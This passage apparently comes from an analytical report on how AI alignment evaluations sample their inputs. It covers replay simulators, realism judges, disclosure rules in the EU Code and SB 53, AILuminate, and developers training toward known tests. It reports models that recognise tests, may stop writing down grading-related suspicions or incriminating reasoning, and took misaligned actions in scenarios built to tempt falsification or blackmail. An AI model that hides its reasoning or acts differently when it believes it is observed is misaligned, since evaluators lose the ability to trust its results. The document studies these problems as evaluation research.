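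- the record of the original session, so that it can return the same result when the new agent makes the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands
- a searchable collection of tool calls and replies from other sessions
- read-only access to online services.

The original record also helps it reproduce faults such as a lost connection. These faults matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

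The researchers tested the simulator's realism by showing a judge based on GPT-5.4 the opening of a session and two possible endings, one real and one simulated, in random order. The judge had to pick the real ending. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds of help. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The researchers alternated between improving the simulator and improving the judge over eight rounds, so the simulator didn't just learn to fool a weak judge.

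An average near 50% doesn't guarantee that each session is convincing. The judge would get the same average if it picked the simulated ending 10% of the time on half the tasks and 89% on the other half. The result also may not hold for newer models. When OpenAI replayed staff tasks with Astra, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the simulated ending 42.6% of the time. The models and the judge had both changed, so this doesn't show that the simulator got worse, but the test needs to be repeated for each new model.

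### What the measures can miss

Two of the three measures work only if models write down their suspicions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a model that may have stopped doing so. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the abilities training and o3's release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to mention its thoughts about grading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. Penalising such thoughts in training could teach models to hide them.

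Models' written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI reports that Astra controls the content of its reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to write down incriminating information. If a future model rarely mentioned being tested, that would then be weaker evidence that it hadn't noticed the test. Reading a model's activations can reveal suspicions it never wrote down, but outside evaluators usually don't have access to the activations.

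The detector doesn't need the tested model's reasoning to be honest. Having GPT-5.2 judge its own conversations is a sensible way to find out what that model can notice, but a more capable model might notice subtler clues. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern about Anthropic's evaluations. The evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

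The detector's nearly equal rates on real and replayed conversations also don't show that the two are indistinguishable. The detector classified each conversation by whether it looked like a test, and most replays look like ordinary use. Its task was not to tell replays from originals, as the judge of the coding sessions had to do. A classifier trained to tell them apart might find differences, especially since the replay software imitated ChatGPT imperfectly.

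### The situations that look most like tests

Replays are convincing because they contain ordinary requests, so they include very few situations in which a model could do exceptional harm. Evaluators have to invent such situations, and the invented ones are easy to recognise. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining why it withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model's output often mentioned being in a test, and Anthropic suspected that the model usually detected the test even when its output didn't mention it, so the company didn't trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency.

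More realistic scenarios would help, but a real emergency might also look like a test. A model's behaviour in tests could be a fair guide to what it would do in an emergency if it would mistake the emergency for a test, but the results might not apply if it would notice that the emergency was real. Evaluators would need examples of real emergencies to find out which is more likely, and they have few.

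## Who makes the choice, and who can check it

Most records of how models behave in real situations belong to the companies that run them. A developer such as OpenAI decides which traffic to sample, which users and products to leave out, whether to count messages or conversations, and which results to publish. Anthropic, for example, withheld its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on blackmail and similar scenarios. Other people control smaller parts of the test distribution Q, and few of them can see the rest.

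### Who controls which part

Users can keep their conversations out of the sample by refusing to let a company use their data, but they have no say in how much the remaining conversations count. Annotators shape a dataset when they write its prompts, but developers choose the annotators. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT and screened them partly on how well their judgements agreed with the researchers'. The contractors had a good deal of freedom, but the screening meant they were likely to use it much as the researchers would have.

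Benchmark authors decide what to do with users' prompts. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders rate 16 alignment benchmarks on eight properties that matter when people use a model, such as whether the benchmark tests how the model handles a vague request. Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote, got partial credit on four of the eight. Arena-Hard, a set of prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, got partial credit on one. Starting from real users' prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that a test measures what users experience. None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether an answer helps the user check it.

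Outside evaluators can write their own inputs, but the developer usually decides how much time they get and which version of the model they test. Standards bodies decide which hazards a common test covers. Regulators can demand documents and explanations, but so far they have left the choice of inputs largely to developers.

### What developers disclose about their prompts

Chalkidis searched three years of public documents on six model families for answers to ten questions, including how the developers chose the prompts they used to collect people's preferences.

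| Models | Fullest account of the choice of prompts | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 2022: customers' prompts, with a cap per user, and without duplicates or personal details | Nothing further |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2022: crowdworkers wrote them on any topic | Nothing further |
| Llama (Meta) | 2023: annotators wrote them | 2025: classifiers helped to select "high-quality prompts" |
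| Gemini (Google) | 2024: chosen to cover safety policies and use cases | Nothing further |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 2024: chosen for variety, richness and complexity, perhaps only for some stages of training | Nothing further |
| Gemma (Google) | None | None |

The details that disappeared were useful. OpenAI's cap on prompts per user, for example, limited the weight of heavy users, which uniform sampling of messages doesn't do. Chalkidis found that newer documents focus on benchmark results and new abilities instead.

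That survey ends in September 2025 and covers prompts for training. OpenAI's 2026 system cards give more information about evaluation inputs. The GPT-5.6 card describes how the company samples the chats it replays, and the GPT-6 Astra card gives the number of coding tasks and the conditions for including one. But the GPT-5.6 card doesn't make clear which sampling unit OpenAI used, and that choice could affect every rate the card reports.

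### Why outsiders can't redo the sample

Even with a perfect description of the sampling, an outsider couldn't repeat it, because the conversations are private. On OpenAI's research blog, Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that often only the labs that built the models hold "the most informative evidence about frontier model behavior". Privacy is a good reason not to publish people's chats, but it also prevents one lab from checking another's figures.

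An outsider can run tests on the public WildChat conversations, but the results are too rough to show that a published rate is wrong. Suppose a developer reports 10 harassing replies per 100,000, and an outside researcher using WildChat finds 50. The developer may have excluded its worst traffic, or WildChat may simply differ from current use, and the researcher can't tell which. OpenAI ran its WildChat tests with all of ChatGPT's safety systems in place, so an outsider who reaches the model another way may also be testing a different product.

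### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect in August 2025 and enforcement was to follow a year later. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and any other large-scale dangers the developer identifies. It covers an everyday failure, such as an invented fact, only if the failure contributes to a danger on that scale.

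*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to evaluations with "external validity". Its glossary defines this as calibrating a test well enough for its results to serve as "a proxy for model behaviour" in other settings, which comes close to requiring that Q resemble the deployment distribution P. But a developer may demonstrate external validity by documenting the test environment, how diverse it is and how it diverges from the real world. The glossary does not prescribe a sample or weighting, or limit the divergence.

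Signatories must also match "the expected use context" of the model. The examples are the tools and software around it, not the mix of things people ask. Consulting communities, including vulnerable groups, is listed only as an optional way to gather information.

The strongest provisions require disclosure to the European Commission's AI Office. Before releasing a model, a signatory must report its relevant evaluation results, its assumptions about how people will use the model, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also update the report if changes in use undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.

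Five examples show what a typical test item looks like but reveal little about the weights. If one kind of input makes up a tenth of a test, five random examples will miss it 59% of the time, and it takes 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The AI Office can ask for more, so it could check Q properly if it has enough staff. The experts who led the drafting wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. The public sees much less, since a signatory needn't publish even a summary of its report on a model it judges to be about as safe as an earlier one, or safer.

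### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, is "very light-touch", according to a state Assembly analysis. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish "summaries" of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

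The law doesn't specify how to choose test inputs. Each large developer writes and publishes its own framework for assessing risk, and must comply with it. A company that promised in its framework to test on a random sample of traffic would be bound by that promise, but the law doesn't require it to make one.

Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that knowingly described a hand-picked sample as representative might break this rule, but someone would have to see the sample to find out.

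### Who wrote the AILuminate test

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit with academics and companies on its board. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of who made which decision. A working group chose 12 hazard categories by consensus. Anyone could join the group, but most members were researchers and engineers. MLCommons then chose three paid suppliers from more than 25 candidates and had them write similar numbers of prompts. Toloka, a company that wrote prompts for the benchmark, describes its work in *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*. It had six weeks and started from 200 example prompts it had written with experts.

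The suppliers had to spread their prompts evenly over the 12 hazards and two types of user, one who asks directly and one who knows a few simple tricks. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, so each hazard counts for a twelfth of the overall score. A chatbot earns the top grade, Excellent, if at most 0.1% of its answers, or 12, break the rules. All 12 could be about weapons of mass destruction, which would be a failure rate of 1.2% for that hazard. The separate grade for that hazard would show this, but a buyer who looked only at the overall grade would miss it. A company that has the grades but not the rates behind them can't recalculate the average to suit its own users.

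Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they held no public comment period and that they wrote the standard in American English and in line with American norms. They didn't use real users' prompts because privacy rules and the nature of the material made that almost impossible. Fifteen volunteers checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, at most 750 in total.

### Training towards a known test

A developer that knows what a test contains can raise its model's score without helping users much. The obvious way is to train on the test questions, but keeping them secret isn't a complete defence. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper from Stanford and Harvard by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies developers who know only which kinds of task a test covers and concentrate their training on those.

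For example, suppose users need ten skills equally, and a published test covers four of them. A developer can train narrowly, reaching 95% on those four and 60% on the other six, or broadly, reaching 85% on all ten. Narrow training scores 95% on the test but averages only 74% across the skills users need. Broad training serves users better, but its test score is ten points lower.

Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test can rule out this kind of problem if it leaves out some tasks that matter. They propose keeping the list of tasks secret and drawing one at random. In the example, a developer that thought all ten skills equally likely to come up would expect 74% from narrow training and 85% from broad training, so it would train broadly. This works even if the evaluator has tests for only four of the skills, as long as the developer doesn't know that.

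More generally, let μ(f) be the share of importance that task f has for society, and π(f) the developer's estimate of the chance that f will come up. If the developer trains to maximise its expected score, society's loss compared with the best possible model is at most

4B × ½ Σ |μ(f) − π(f)|,

where B is the largest difference in score that any two models could have on one task. A well-informed developer that assumes the evaluator is equally well informed will therefore train for what matters. But the loss can't exceed B in any case, so the bound is informative only if the sum, including the factor of ½, is below a quarter.

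The developer can also work out what the hidden test covers from the results of each round. Suppose the developer in the example starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that the test covers all ten skills and a 20% chance that it covers only the four. After two rounds in which the evaluator reveals that the task came from the four, the developer should raise that 20% to 61%. Narrow training then has an expected score of about 87% and becomes the better choice.

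Using more tasks in each round makes the score less noisy but speeds up the leak. Truong and colleagues bound the loss when a developer that began with the right beliefs has seen m tasks out of N possible ones:

loss ≤ 4B × m/(m + N).

This bound becomes uninformative once m reaches a third of N. With 1,000 possible tasks, that happens after 34 rounds of ten tasks or four rounds of 100. If the standard deviation of scores across tasks is 20 points, the standard error of the average score is about six points with ten tasks and two with 100.

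The analysis assumes the developer cares only about its score, but real companies also lose customers if their models fail on untested tasks. That pressure should help most with failures that customers notice. It does little to stop a model from quietly deceiving its users or helping someone harm a third party, which are the failures alignment tests are meant to catch.

### Published, hidden and rotating tests

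Outsiders cannot check a hidden test for mistakes. Only because a list of harmful requests had been published could Chouldechova and colleagues show that it included nearly harmless ones. The organization that runs a hidden test may also have interests of its own. Gray Swan, for instance, keeps its test items private and sells other tests to the developers it ranks.

As a compromise, MLCommons draws its practice prompts and its official prompts at random from the same pool and keeps the official ones secret. Outsiders can inspect the practice prompts as a fair sample of Q, and a developer can't memorise the official ones. But the developer also learns from the practice set what kinds of task to train for. For the 12 hazards, this is welcome, because MLCommons wants chatbots to become safer on them. The danger is in what version 1.0 leaves out, such as long conversations and expert attackers.

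MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve to rotate into the official test. This stops models from scoring well by memorising prompts, but if the new prompts cover the same hazards in the same proportions, training for those hazards still raises the score as much as before. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to keep adding kinds of task they had previously missed. But then this year's score and last year's are averages over different inputs. An evaluator could partly avoid this problem by keeping a fixed, published part for comparisons over time and a hidden part that changes. If a model's score rose only on the published part, narrow training would be a likely explanation.

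### Whose situations should count

Even an evaluator with access to every conversation would have to decide how much weight to give each person. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are in a mental-health crisis. Model A fails 10% of the time with them and 0.5% of the time with everyone else, while model B's rates are 4% and 1%.

| Weighting | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to use | 0.69% | 1.06% |
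| Both groups equally | 5.25% | 2.50% |
| Only the group most at risk | 10% | 4% |

The best argument for weighting people by how much they use a product is that the result forecasts how many failures will happen, and the evaluator has little room to impose a view of which requests matter. OpenAI's replays come closest to this weighting. But it gives no weight to people who don't use the product, even if the product harms them. For example, someone who has never messaged a chatbot could lose their savings to a scam it helped to write.

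Weighting groups equally prevents a large majority from hiding a small group's bad experience. MLCommons does something like this for languages, with a full set of 24,000 prompts for each, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for a similar reason. But somebody has to draw the boundaries between groups, and splitting one group into two doubles its weight, much as near-copies of a response can distort a reward model. Equal numbers of prompts don't guarantee equal quality either. Ghosh and colleagues say the main suppliers of the Hindi prompts relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture.

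Others would put the people most at risk first, because they suffer the worst harm and are often least able to protect themselves. To improve on those Hindi prompts, MLCommons commissioned the Indian organisation Tattle to write 1,000 new ones on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes, with help from social workers, psychologists and journalists. It also asked psychiatrists at Stanford to judge chatbots' answers about suicide, because they may recognise dangers that ordinary annotators miss. Such specialists are scarce, and a developer that optimised for these cases alone might produce a chatbot that treats every sad message as an emergency.

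The argument for public deliberation is that these weights are value judgements, which no amount of test data can settle. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic researchers wrote in 2022 that such questions shouldn't be left to researchers alone, and suggested that an independent organisation might oversee them. Public input has had at least one small result. Anthropic added a line on disability rights to the principles it uses to train Claude, and Chalkidis thinks it probably came from a 2024 study in which members of the public asked for AI systems that understand people with disabilities. But this group influenced a principle and didn't choose test inputs. Deliberation is also slow, and no assembly could read 12,000 prompts. If the debate about which tasks to test were open, developers would also learn what to train for.

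A public body could reasonably set the broad weights, such as how much worse a failure with a suicidal user is than an invented citation, and let specialists write the prompts in private. Until one does, evaluators have little reason to make everyone use a single average.

### Reporting results by group

If an evaluator publishes the failure rate for each group of inputs, or stratum, readers can apply whatever weights they prefer. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose replacing single scores with alignment profiles of roughly this kind. In their reporting template, evaluators also state how much the test differed from the deployment they want to draw conclusions about.

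Results for individual strata are less certain because they rest on smaller samples. AILuminate's 12 hazards and two types of user make 24 strata of about 500 prompts each. By the rule of three, finding no failures puts the failure rate below 0.025% for the whole test, but only below 0.6% for a single stratum. If the strata are independent, there is also a 71% chance that at least one of the 24 will show a statistically significant change at the 5% level when nothing has changed. These are good reasons to publish counts and intervals with the breakdown, but not to withhold it.

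Breaking down results by group makes the weights visible. This is probably the easiest improvement available, since evaluators must already know which group each prompt belongs to. It can't reveal a bad choice of prompts within a group, or a group that nobody thought of.

### Registering the distribution in advance

Kaur compares AI evaluation with drug testing. Disasters such as thalidomide led regulators to require trials that are large enough to detect harm and whose designs are registered beforehand. Without registration, an evaluator can try several samples and publish the most favorable one. Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs, and a developer draws ten samples of 1,000 from the same distribution. The lowest of the ten failure rates will average about 0.55%, even though every sample was drawn fairly. If the developer can also vary the exclusions or the weights, it has even more results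 to choose from.

OpenAI registered two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4. Its researchers disclosed the dates and what they had changed in between, so readers can judge how much to trust the second set. But the company also chose what to register, and registration can't make an unrepresentative sample representative.

An evaluator could register a hidden test without exposing it by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompts and their weights beforehand. The evaluator could then show the full set to an auditor, or release it once it is out of use. Anyone who received the set could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it.

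### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outsiders could check a private sample without publishing anyone's messages if they worked inside the company. They could draw their own random sample from the logs, measure how each exclusion changes the failure rate, and take away only the totals. This is the only remedy discussed here that deals directly with private logs.

Signatories of the European code already promise outside evaluators a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, access to its private reasoning where appropriate, and enough time. The code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, so Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra were very short by that standard. The code also mentions access to test sets and past results, but not to user traffic. An evaluator could therefore receive everything the code lists and still be unable to check a replay of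 that traffic.

The evaluators' independence matters as much as their access. The code's definition rules out any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A firm that earns most of its income from one laboratory would have trouble meeting that definition. Government institutes don't have that conflict, but they need staff whom the laboratories also want to hire. The laboratories also have legitimate security worries, since each additional person with access to private chats or unreleased models is a risk.

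### Shared public datasets

Sheahan and Carroll recommend that laboratories help build open datasets from people who consent to publication, and compare failure rates on those datasets with failure rates on private traffic. Each laboratory would publish only how closely the rates match, so it would not release any private conversations. Anyone could then run the same inputs on every developer's models. Records of agents at work are needed most, because WildChat consists of chats and predicts agents' failures poorly.

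People who agree to publish their conversations may avoid the sensitive subjects on which failures matter most. Developers can also train on a public dataset, either deliberately or by collecting it from the web. Failure rates on the dataset could then fall while the rates in real use stayed the same. Only the developer can check this, because comparing the two rates requires its private logs. A shared dataset therefore works best if independent evaluators inside the laboratory repeat the comparison for each new model.
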